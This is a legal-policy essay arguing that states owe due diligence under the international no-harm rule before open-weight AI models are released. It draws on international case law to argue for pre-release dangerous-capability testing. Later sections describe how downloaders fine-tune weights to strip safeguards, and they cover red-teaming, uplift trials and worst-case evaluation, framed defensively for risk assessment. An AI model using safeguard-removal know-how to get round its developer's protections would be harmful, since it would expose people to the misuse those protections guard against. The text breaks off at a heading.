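# Due diligence before open-weight AI release: required safeguards and the marginal-risk argument

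## Open weights and the no-harm rule

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Because people around the world can download it, a release in one country can contribute to harm in another. The no-harm rule, an old rule of international law, obliges a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. To comply, a state must exercise due diligence, which is the care a reasonable state would take in the circumstances. Applying this rule to the release of a capable open-weight model raises two questions. What would the state have to ensure before a developer under its jurisdiction releases the weights? And may the state argue that the release adds little risk because similar models are already available elsewhere?

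No international court has ruled on either question. Lawyers have to reason by analogy from cases about smelter fumes, naval mines and greenhouse gases, and some think the analogy fails from the start.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. Those numbers are the weights, also called parameters, and a capable language model has billions of them. Training sets their values: a computer works through huge amounts of text or other data and adjusts the numbers little by little until the outputs improve. This is expensive, but its product is a file, and a file is cheap to copy. Whoever has the file, some fairly standard software and enough computing hardware has the model. (The developer may still keep its training data and code private, which is why "open-weight" is more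 exact than "open-source".)

Most commercial use relies on hosted access rather than open weights. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests and receive only the answers. If someone uses a hosted model to write malware, the developer can detect it by scanning traffic and close the account. If the model gives dangerous help that testing missed, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the corrected version with their next request. In the worst case, the developer can switch the model off.

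Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the controls it has over a hosted model. Users can run their copies on their own or rented machines, so the developer does not see their requests, and banning them has no effect because they need no account. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people with bad intentions have good reason not to. Deleting the download page does not stop people who already have the file from copying it and posting it elsewhere. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but this helps only against people the developer can find and sue. Downloaders can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. How well built-in safeguards survive fine-tuning is a separate technical problem.

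Timing matters most for the law here. A government that discovers a danger in a hosted model can still order a repair. Once the weights are released, it can prosecute people who misuse the model in its territory, warn other governments and help patch vulnerable systems, but it can no longer do much about the model itself. The state therefore has to take whatever care it owes over the model before release.

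### Fumes, mines and the duty of prevention

Discussions of the no-harm rule usually start with the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land across the border, and the two governments set up a tribunal by treaty. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory. This applied only if the case was of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence established the injury.

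*Corfu Channel* (1949) concerned naval mines, not pollution. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew of the minefield and gave no warning. The Court said that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to infringe another state's rights. It added that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what was happening there.

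In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice traced the modern duty to prevent environmental harm back through both cases. Unlike judgments, advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great authority on what the law is. The Court said the duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred.

The fullest written version of the no-harm rule is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law. Article 3 requires the state under whose jurisdiction or control an activity takes place (the "state of origin") to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least to minimise the risk of it. "Significant" means more than detectable, but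 the harm need not be serious or substantial. The risks covered include a low probability of disaster, which is how many people would describe the danger from a very capable model. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly merely took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). They bind states only so far as they restate customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

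A state that takes proper care does not break the no-harm rule merely because harm follows. The legal scholar Kenny (2023) therefore regards "no-harm rule" as a confusing label, though it remains the common one.

### Why the state answers for a company's release

Most developers of open-weight models are private companies, and a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. The acts of a state's organs are attributed to it, meaning that they count as its own, so if a government laboratory published a model's weights, that would be an act of the state. A company's upload would be attributed to the state only if the state directed or controlled it.

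In response to the argument that private emissions are not attributable to states, the International Court of Justice said that attribution of private conduct is beside the point. States have a due diligence duty to regulate private actors, and the conduct attributed to the state is its own failure to do so. There is also a diplomatic precedent in the Swiss government's response to the Sandoz chemical accident, which polluted the Rhine in 1986. The International Law Commission notes that the government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. For AI, the possible breach would be the state's failure to adopt or enforce a rule, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities before publication, rather than the upload itself.

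Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, a study of due diligence and AI, argue that a state of origin breaches the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and it has failed to compensate for it. In its later opinion, however, the Court treated damage as unnecessary for responsibility as such, and said that the duties to stop a breach and not to repeat it apply whether or not there is harm. If that reasoning extends beyond the climate, a government could object to a reckless release before anyone had misused the model. A later objection would do little good, because the release cannot be undone. To obtain compensation, a claimant would still have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the state's failure and the claimant's own injury, which could be very hard if the attacker had several models to choose from.

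Another question is which state owes the duty of due diligence. A company in one country may upload a model to a hosting platform run from a second, and someone in a third may download it and attack a hospital in a fourth. The Commission's articles assign the duty first by territory, and where several states have jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. During the drafting, though, developing countries resisted the idea that a state should answer for risks that a foreign company controls. Pemmaraju, the Commission's last special rapporteur on the subject, says they had in mind the Bhopal gas disaster in India, at a plant managed by an American corporation. A 1989 proposal would have made the state of origin accountable only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that the activity carried an appreciable risk. A later version presumed such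 knowledge unless evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries.

For open weights, the natural candidate for the state of origin is the developer's state. The developer normally tests the model, applies safeguards and decides to publish there, so that state is best placed to intervene while intervention can still work. The host's state and the user's state may also have duties, but from here on "state of origin" means the developer's state.

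### Does the rule reach published weights at all?

The case against applying the no-harm rule to open weights begins with Article 1 of the International Law Commission's articles, which covers only activities that risk transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission's commentary adds that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. For example, stockpiling weapons may count as a hazardous activity because explosives can go off by accident, but the later use of those weapons in war is not a consequence of storing them. A file of model weights resembles a stockpile that cannot explode, and in the scenarios that worry governments most, the harm comes about because a person decides to misuse it.

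An earlier draft of the commentary, which the International Law Commission (2001) circulated that June, was even more explicit that harm had to result from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". The final text omits those words. Defenders of a wider rule can cite the omission, but it is weak support because the final text keeps the stockpile example, which illustrates much the same point.

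The sceptics' other argument draws on cyber operations, the nearest field in which states have discussed due diligence at length. Kenny argues that due diligence is a standard of care attached to a specific rule, not a free-standing duty, and that the International Court of Justice has always identified that rule before deciding how much care is required. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the Court expressly declined to lay down a general jurisprudence for all duties of prevention. Kenny finds no specific rule for cyber operations with enough state practice behind it. States have agreed on a 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, but it lists the relevant principle among "voluntary, non-binding" norms. On this view, scholars who find a binding duty are describing the law they would like to have.

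Governments disagree on whether due diligence in cyberspace is a binding duty. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a survey of national positions compiled at a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, reports that Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada treat it as voluntary. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and many others regard it as binding, and the African Union took the same position in 2024. Israel gives the most developed reason for doubt. It argues that in environmental law the state typically controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised.

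Even states that accept a binding duty often interpret it narrowly, as a duty to stop a hacking group operating on their territory once they know about it. Norway considers the duty binding but sees no legal basis at present for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. A 2021 report by the UN experts tied the norm to cases where a state is aware of wrongful activity or has received notice of it in good faith, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute. Under such a duty, a state would have no obligation on the day a developer publishes a model, because there would not yet be any wrongful activity to know about.

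Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, think the argument over a special cyber rule is a distraction. They argue that general international law already contains a "patchwork" of duties to protect others from harm, and that it applies to new technology by default unless states have made an exception. Their main disagreement with Kenny is over this default, because Kenny wants evidence that states have accepted a duty for this field in particular.

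A critic of open release could rely on either of two general duties in the patchwork of due diligence obligations. The *Corfu Channel* duty covers acts contrary to the rights of other states and, on one reading, requires no physical damage, so it could cover digital harm. But it concerns acts that emanate from a state's territory or pass through it, and a person who has downloaded a model may do everything on a computer elsewhere. The no-harm rule fits better because it applies to risky activities, here the release, and a foreseeable risk is enough to trigger it. However, the International Law Commission limited this rule to physical consequences.

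Coco and Dias answer that the limit belongs to the articles and not to customary law. The commentary partly supports them. In it, the Commission says it adopted the limit to keep the topic manageable, and mentions harm from monetary and socio-economic policy as what it wanted to leave out. Coco and Dias also cite practice that recognises non-physical harm, such as anxiety over potential nuclear damage and the cost of relocating a population. Both examples start from a physical danger, which makes them weaker evidence. Costa Rica's official position is better evidence, though it comes from only one state. Costa Rica states outright that the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm covers non-physical harm, including harm through information technology.

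The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 helps show how a state might be responsible for harm when someone else chooses to misuse a model. Britain had to pay for failing to stop the departure of warships built in its ports, which Confederate crews then used against American shipping. The parallel with a downloaded model is close because the ships did their damage far from Britain and in other people's hands. Kenny would object that a treaty between the two countries set the duties in that case, and that states never generally accepted the arbitrators' reading of due diligence. Both points are fair, but the case still shows that it is not strange to hold a state responsible for letting a dangerous product leave its territory when it could foresee what the buyers would do.

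Israel's distinction is also much weaker when applied to a release, because a frontier model that has not yet been published is far more like the power plant than the network. Network traffic is diffuse and no government can watch all of it, whereas publishing a model is a single decision that one identifiable company makes, usually after months of preparation.

Some writers argue for a duty on other grounds. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI development because of the possible risk of human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against grave and irreversible harm, and on the right to life in human rights law. Their argument avoids the dispute over physical consequences, but it depends on treating precaution as a general principle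 of international law, which is contested. Because it rests on the risk of extinction, it also offers little help with a model that only makes it easier to steal from bank accounts. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article on AI systems that act on their own, makes the wider claim more cautiously, saying that international law "arguably" requires care from states that allow such systems to be developed on their territory, including care against misuse by private persons.

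The argument for applying the no-harm rule seems strongest where the eventual injury is physical, as with a pathogen or an attack that shuts down a power grid. The rule has always dealt with death, illness and damaged property abroad, so the remaining doubt concerns the human choice that comes between the model's release and the harm. The argument is much weaker for disinformation or purely financial loss, where it is also disputed whether the rule covers that kind of harm.

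The law may become clearer, because in 2025 the International Law Commission took up due diligence in international law as a topic in its own right and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as special rapporteur. According to its announcement, a lecture by Ridings addresses whether the Court has made room for a general obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular rules. Commission members are debating the same point. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the environmental duty of prevention as one specialised form of it, which would leave room for others. He also warned against extending environmental practice to all of international law. The Commission will probably not give an answer for years, and developers will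 publish many models in the meantime. The discussion below therefore considers what the no-harm rule requires if it does apply to open weights.

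## What due diligence requires of a state

If the no-harm rule covers open weights, it requires a state to exercise due diligence. This is an obligation of conduct, so a court judges whether the state made a proper effort. The International Court of Justice described it this way in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment and applied that description to environmental harm in its climate opinion. A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm as far as possible, but it is not required to succeed in all circumstances.

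With an obligation of result, only the outcome counts. The Paris Agreement on climate change contains obligations of both result and conduct. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate plan, and a party that never submits one is in breach however hard it tried. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct. Oyarzábal points out that the distinction can blur, because once a rule establishes what diligence requires in a given context, performing that conduct becomes the required result. If it became settled law that a state must have capable models tested before release, a government that had ordered no test could not defend itself by citing its other efforts.

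Strict liability goes further than due diligence and makes a state pay for damage even if it was careful. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada relied on that treaty and did not have to prove that the Soviet Union had been careless. No treaty imposes strict liability for AI, so a claimant would have to show that the state had not taken enough care.

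Corporate due diligence means the checks a firm makes before it buys another firm, or to find out whether its own operations and suppliers harm people. A state may meet its own due diligence duty partly by requiring such checks, but the two are separate. Excellent internal testing by a developer does not show that the state was diligent if no official asked for the results, and a state is not in breach merely because a developer deceived a competent regulator. Oyarzábal notes that the International Law Commission has yet to draw a clear line between the two kinds, and doubts whether it can.

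### Care in proportion to the risk

A state owes more care as the possible harm becomes more likely or more severe. In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called due diligence a variable concept. The Chamber said that riskier activities call for a stricter standard, and that prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploration, which is less risky than extraction. It added that measures that are sufficient at one time may become insufficient in light of new scientific or technological knowledge.

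In 2024 the full tribunal gave an opinion on climate change and the oceans. It assessed risk by the probability or foreseeability of harm and by its severity, and called the standard for greenhouse gas pollution stringent. The International Court of Justice adopted both points in 2025. It also told states to consider the long-term risks that today's activities may pose.

On this scale, a state would owe little care over a small model that drafts passable emails, and a great deal over one that can break into well-defended networks with little human help. The standard could also change between two releases by the same company. If researchers discovered a cheap way to remove a type of safeguard, a government that had reasonably relied on that safeguard the year before could no longer do so. Long-term risk matters more than usual for open weights because the file stays in circulation while methods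 for modifying it improve.

The "stringent" standard does not automatically apply to AI. The Court used it for climate change, a risk that it considered indisputably established, based on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and to which every state contributes. There is no such agreement about the danger of open-weight models. A critic of a particular release can use the scale from the climate opinion, but still has to show where the release falls on it, with evidence about that model.

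The evidence need not show that harm is likely. In its 2001 articles on prevention, the International Law Commission defined risk by the combined effect of an accident's probability and its magnitude. The definition expressly includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Without the second category, the duty of prevention would not cover activities such as running a nuclear power station, where accidents are very rare but can ruin a region. A one in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has the same expected toll as an event certain to kill 100 people. The Commission did not prescribe this calculation or put a figure on "low". It did tie risk to what a properly informed observer had or ought to have appreciated, which excludes merely imaginable catastrophes. So if a developer reports that its model would probably not help anyone to make a biological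 weapon, the state still has to ask how likely it is that the model would.

### What a state ought to have known

A state's duty of due diligence covers dangers that it knew or ought to have known about. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the law treats a state as knowing what reasonable vigilance would have revealed. A state therefore cannot escape its duty by declining to look, though it is not expected to guard against a danger that nobody could have discovered. The Commission adopted the "knew or ought to have known" test in its commentary to the 2001 articles. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court similarly held that the duty to act begins when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it.

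In *Corfu Channel*, which is sometimes cited for the same idea, the Court inferred actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence, including the close watch Albania kept on the coast where the mines lay. A claimant needs constructive knowledge only if it lacks evidence of that kind, as a foreign government usually would when complaining about a model it had never seen before publication.

Oyarzábal has asked the Commission to analyse "ought to have known" more closely. He says the test has always included the vigilance expected of good government as well as actual notice, and that states should be expected to know more as technology improves, citing cyberspace as an example.

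A government could learn a good deal about an unpublished model from the developer's test results, the performance of the previous model in the series and what closed models of similar size can already do. If the last version came close to a dangerous level of skill in biology, officials could hardly claim to be surprised if the next one reached it. They would not need to know who would misuse the model, because the release itself creates the risk. But users may discover an ability months after release that no competent tester had thought to look for. A state that arranged good tests would not be in breach merely because those tests missed it.

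### The climate opinion's factors, applied to a release

The International Court of Justice listed several elements that help determine what diligence requires in a particular situation. It was writing about greenhouse gases, so applying them to AI means reasoning by analogy.

The Court first requires a state to take appropriate measures. The state needs a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement that covers public and private operators, and must be vigilant enough to make it work. For open weights, this suggests that some authority must know about a release in advance and have the legal power to delay or stop it. A law that only fines developers after a release would be a poor substitute. A company's voluntary promise to test might be enough for a modest model, but for a dangerous one the government would need some way to check that the company had kept its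 promise.

The Court also expects states to actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how probable and how serious the harm is. On climate, they can turn to the IPCC. No such panel examines each AI model before release, and the company that wants to release the model holds much of the best evidence. A diligent government would therefore need access to the developer's results and people able to evaluate them critically. States are also expected to use readily available technology that reduces a risk, taking cost into account. If a developer could remove dangerous material from its training data at low cost, officials should at least ask why it has not.

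The relevant international rules and standards include treaties, non-binding norms and recommended technical practices. This matters for AI, which has few binding international rules but many codes and guidelines. A state that ignored a widely followed testing practice would need to give a reason. However, the Court gave particular attention to decisions by the conferences of the parties to the climate treaties, in which nearly every state takes part. A code written by a few governments or companies is weaker evidence of what states in general regard as reasonable.

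The Court calls a state's capabilities a key factor. It looks at national circumstances and does not rely only on the division between developed and developing countries. A state's obligations become more demanding as its capacity grows. For a release, a government would be judged by what it could have found out and done with the staff, money and expertise it had or could have obtained.

Druzin and colleagues treat precaution as a general principle that could support a duty to regulate AI. The Court's opinion gives it a more modest role, using it, where applicable, to decide how much care a state owes under an existing duty. The Court agreed with the Seabed Disputes Chamber that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If volunteers using a model planned a dangerous experiment better than volunteers without it, but the trial was too small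 to rule out chance, the government could not treat that uncertainty as a reason to disregard the risk. But the usual formulation of precaution, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures. It supports a month's delay for a larger trial more readily than a ban on all open models.

Due diligence also includes procedural duties. The Court uses its cases on environmental impact assessment to derive a general requirement to assess environmental risks. For AI, the equivalent would be a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests how far a model could help to cause serious harm. A state can be answerable for its procedural and substantive duties separately, so a government that skipped the assessment might be in breach even if the model turned out to be harmless.

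Notification and consultation are harder to apply to open-weight models. The Court requires them when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and other states' involvement is necessary to work out how to prevent it. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, the state of origin notifies the states likely to be affected and waits up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. That procedure suits a chemical plant beside a border river, but it is not obvious which states a downloadable model will affect, and the developer may have replaced the model within six months. It would be more practical to warn other countries' cybersecurity agencies what kinds of software flaw the model can find, early enough for them to organise repairs. The articles allow a state to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, so the warning need not include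 details that would help someone misuse the model.

The Court treats cooperation as a separate customary duty for protecting the environment, so its extension to AI is especially uncertain. The duty does not oblige states to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts towards collective action and may not present their contribution as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. For AI, this could mean sharing test methods, discussing common danger thresholds and helping governments that cannot evaluate models themselves. The Court reasons that uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. Uncoordinated restrictions on releasing weights may also achieve little, because people who cannot get a model from one country may find a similar one in another.

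### The same model in two states

Suppose a company has finished a model and could publish it from either of two countries. The company's tests suggest that, after fine-tuning, the model would help someone with basic laboratory training grow a dangerous pathogen. The first country has an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which has secure computers and employs biologists. In the second, a small digital ministry oversees the technology industry, and nobody in government has ever tested a model.

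In the first country, due diligence would probably require the institute to repeat the company's tests and fine-tune the model itself to see what a capable attacker could get from it. Before the release, the results would have to reach someone with the power to stop it. If officials left the institute's report unread, the state would still fall short, because the International Court of Justice requires vigilance in enforcement as well as suitable rules.

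The second country would not have to build a laboratory. The Court accepts that a state may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures if it lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it properly. But the Court says that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. The Commission also expected every government, including poor ones, to exercise basic vigilance and do some monitoring of hazardous activities. The ministry could, at little cost, require the company to hand over its test results, ask an institute abroad to check them and hold up publication until it had an answer. Oyarzábal suggests that international cooperation should help states meet obligations that exceed their own capacity.

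If the company had concealed its results, the ministry that had asked for them and received a false report would have a good defence. The first government would have a weaker one, since its own testers could have discovered the danger.

This gives the company a reason to publish from the second country, although the file and the danger to everyone else are the same. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber considered whether mining companies might similarly seek sponsorship from developing states with lighter rules. It held that sponsoring states generally have the same obligations, and warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". But it was interpreting a specific treaty, and even there it accepted that a state's capacity could affect how it applied precaution. The climate opinion leaves much more room for differences between states. For open weights, the Chamber's concern seems the better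 guide where a company has picked a country for its lax rules, since that choice would otherwise defeat the duty.

The reason a country has no institute also matters. A wealthy state that has hosted leading AI developers for years and never hired anyone to test their models has chosen not to have the capacity. Under the law, it would be judged by the resources it could have used. This reasoning is less convincing for a small state where the company has only a registered office and trains its models on rented computers elsewhere.

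### How much of the environmental model carries over

Most of these factors come from environmental law, although due diligence is older. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024) traces it to nineteenth-century state practice and arbitration on neutrality and the protection of foreigners and their property. In its current project, the International Law Commission is considering which parts of the modern standard apply generally.

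Ridings's first report, dated 4 March 2026, is mainly a survey. According to the International Law Commission's guide to the topic, the report reviews material from the late nineteenth century to the present, identifies the issues to examine and discusses what form the final product might take. Ridings introduced the report on 29 June, members debated it from 30 June to 6 July, and Ridings summed up the next day, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). At the same session, the Commission sent draft articles on piracy to its drafting committee but nothing on due diligence. The project has therefore not yet produced any rule that a government or court could apply to an AI release.

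In the July debate, Oyarzábal warned against extending environmental practice to other fields, because its procedures developed inside particular regimes and the Commission itself had adapted due diligence to each subject it dealt with. He understood the appeal of using environmental and climate law as a template, since those fields have the most detailed procedures. But he wanted a proper comparison between fields first, to separate the common elements from those that would apply elsewhere "only through distortion".

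*ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* (French and Stephens, 2014) described a project by the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, to find out how far different fields share an understanding of due diligence. Oyarzábal says that the association discontinued the study group because it lacked a workable method.

If courts heed this warning, some factors are more likely than others to apply to open-weight releases. Oyarzábal finds that reasonableness, state control, good government and foreseeability have accompanied due diligence since the nineteenth century. A requirement to have suitable laws, enforce them and find out about foreseeable dangers fits those ideas. Formal impact assessments, precaution and the six-month notification procedure depend much more on environmental practice. If they didn't apply, the case for detailed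 procedural duties would be weaker, but the case for testing probably wouldn't be, because a government that ought to know what a model can do needs a way to find out.

### Can so flexible a standard condemn anything?

A sceptic may say that these requirements don't bind an unwilling government, because officials can always argue that their measures were "reasonable" or "appropriate", or that nothing better was "available". There is no agreed level at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. Oyarzábal himself calls reasonableness "crucial but indeterminate". He wants the Commission to give clear guidance without making the rules too rigid for states.

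States have nevertheless lost cases under standards of this kind, including Britain in the *Alabama* arbitration and Albania in *Corfu Channel*. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court found that Serbia had violated its treaty duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, on factories beside a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify, but that Argentina had failed to prove a breach of Uruguay's substantive duties to protect the river.

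These cases answer only part of the objection. Albania gave no warning and Serbia did nothing to prevent the massacre, while Uruguay missed a procedural step, which a court could easily verify. A claim against a government that investigated a risk and then judged it badly is much harder to win.

The climate opinion makes the standard somewhat firmer. The International Court of Justice said that whether a significant risk exists, and how each element of due diligence applies, should be determined objectively, so a state cannot settle the matter by saying it was satisfied with its own efforts. Subedi (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, writes that the Court appears to have turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard. The opinion also has political support, since the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution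 in late May 2026 to put it into practice, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*. But the Court was not judging any particular state, and the opinion's strength will be unclear until the Court decides a contested case.

For open weights, a capable state could plausibly be found in breach of the standard if it had no power to stop a release, never asked what the model could do, or ignored alarming test results. The standard would be much harder to apply if competent testers in two governments read the same ambiguous results, and one government allowed publication while the other refused. Domestic negligence law has a similar limit when competent doctors disagree about a treatment. Many disputes over open-weight models are likely to be of this kind unless states agree on what a test must include and which results should stop a release.

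## Testing for dangerous capabilities before publication

The legal argument for mandatory testing of open-weight models relies mainly on two river disputes in which the International Court of Justice ruled on when a government must assess a risky project.

### What the Court requires before work begins

*Pulp Mills* concerned a factory that a private company, Botnia, built in Uruguay on a river shared with Argentina. Both governments accepted that Uruguay had to carry out an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects, but they disagreed about what it had to contain. Argentina relied on detailed international guidelines. Uruguay answered that the content was a national matter and that no state had to assess remote or purely speculative risks.

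The International Court of Justice (2010) held that an environmental impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence. General international law does not specify what an assessment must include, so each state decides, considering the project's size, its likely harm and the need for due diligence in conducting the assessment. The assessment must come before the project, and monitoring must continue once operations start.

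Five years later the Court decided two joined cases about the San Juan River, which runs between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Nicaragua had dredged the river, and Costa Rica had built a road beside it. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) applies the duty to any proposed activity, industrial or not, that may cause significant harm across a border. The state must first do a preliminary screening for the risk of such harm, and must carry out a full assessment only if there is a risk.

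In 2006 Nicaragua studied the effects of dredging, mainly on its own environment, and concluded that the work would not much change the flow of Costa Rica's Colorado River. Experts for both sides later agreed. The Court found that the dredging posed no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had not needed to do a full assessment.

The International Court of Justice (2015) found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the risk of a road it was building, but not its substantive environmental obligations. The road was nearly 160 km long and followed a river for more than 100 km, in places within five metres of the bank. Costa Rica said its officials had made a preliminary assessment and found no significant risk, but it produced no evidence of that assessment. The Court rejected three studies from 2012 to 2015 because they measured damage from stretches of road that already existed,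 when the duty was to evaluate the risk beforehand. It also rejected Costa Rica's plea of emergency, partly because the road would take years to finish, but left open whether a real emergency could ever excuse a state.

A government that thinks a model is harmless enough to skip the full evaluation should therefore write down its reasons before the release. Testing the model a month after publication would not make up for the omission. If a government allowed the release of an untested model because foreign competitors were about to publish theirs, it would have to explain why its claim of emergency was stronger than Costa Rica's.

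### From a pulp mill to a model

The easiest step in the analogy is from industrial projects to other planned activities, because the Court has already made that extension. The developer's private status does not matter either, since Botnia was also a company.

The type of harm is a much bigger obstacle. These rulings all concern the environment, as does the general duty to assess risks in the Court's climate opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). A cyberattack on a bank is not environmental harm, and an epidemic that someone starts on purpose isn't either, in the ordinary sense.

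Supporters of mandatory testing have to rely on the Court's reasoning in *Pulp Mills* that a state cannot claim to have been vigilant about a danger it never examined. That reasoning seems to apply to a model as much as to a factory. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) gives this reading some support. Its commentary describes preventing harm to people and property, as well as to the environment, as an accepted principle in many treaties. But its examples are subjects such as nuclear accidents, space objects and hazardous waste, and the Court has not yet extended the duty to assess in this way.

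Assessors can also predict less about the effects of releasing a model than about those of building a mill. Engineers can estimate what a mill will discharge, and in *Pulp Mills* the parties compared computer models of where the river would carry it. Nobody can calculate in the same way who will download a model and what they will do with it. Testers can measure what the model would enable such a person to do, but assessing the risk also requires estimating how many people would try and how well their targets could defend themselves. In the case of Costa Rica's road, the Court similarly considered the steep slopes, the storms and the protected wetlands nearby as well as the road itself. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the surroundings would include hospitals and town councils that rarely update their computers.

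The case for prior assessment is in one respect stronger for a model than for a mill, because nobody can recall published weights. Uruguay's regulator could still sample the river and order changes after the mill opened. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is hard even to find out how widely a published model has spread or what people use it for.

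A foreign government would also find it harder than Argentina did to gather its own evidence, because it would have nothing to measure until the developer gave someone access to the model. Argentina complained that Uruguay had far better access to the facts about the mill. The Court was not persuaded, because Argentina had taken many measurements itself and Uruguay's data had been available to it.

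Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate AI from precaution and the right to life, so they would not need the environmental analogy. But they want states to act against a threat whose probability nobody knows, and it is hard to see what preliminary screening would do under that rule. The Court's approach is more practical for ordinary releases because it gives governments a reason to leave most models alone.

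### Screening first, then a full evaluation

For AI, the screening would have to be quick and easy, because developers publish new models constantly. An official could often rely on the developer's own test scores and earlier models' results. A small translation model would need nothing more. If this evidence suggested a model might help with a serious attack, the model would then undergo a full dangerous-capability evaluation.

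A single number, such as the amount of computing power used in training, could be useful as one sign among several, but it should not replace this judgement. A computing threshold has the same weaknesses as the list of hazardous activities that the International Law Commission considered attaching to its articles. The Commission decided against the list because technology would soon make it out of date and because the risk depends mostly on the particular application and how it is run.

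The climate opinion offers some support for this division of labour. The Court thought it could be reasonable to assess greenhouse gas emissions through general procedures covering many activities, but wanted particularly significant projects assessed individually. By analogy, a state could use one standard procedure for ordinary models and examine the most capable ones individually.

### Why testing the released model gives only a lower bound

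*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes three main ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. Automated assessments give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.

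Testers can apply all three to the model as the developer intends to publish it. This makes sense for a hosted model, because the public will get roughly that version. But people who download weights can change them, and Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Testing the released model gives a lower bound on how well an attacker could make it perform a dangerous task. An attacker can make different versions from the weights and will keep the one that performs the task best. The released model is one of those versions, since the attacker can leave it unchanged, so the best version performs at least as well and may perform far better.

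In a worst-case evaluation, testers act as attackers and modify the model before measuring it, to get closer to the model's maximum dangerous capability. This too gives only a lower bound, because testers try a limited number of modifications over a few weeks or months, while attackers can keep trying for as long as copies of the weights exist.

How far testers should go depends on the attacker they have in mind. Zhang proposes specifying the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the evaluation starts. The idea follows medicine, where researchers register how they will analyse a trial before they run it. The scheme is only a proposal, but it addresses a difficulty for governments. Zhang finds that developers often leave these assumptions vague or unstated, and a finding that a model is safe in the hands of a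 lone student is little evidence that it is safe in the hands of a criminal group with a million dollars.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

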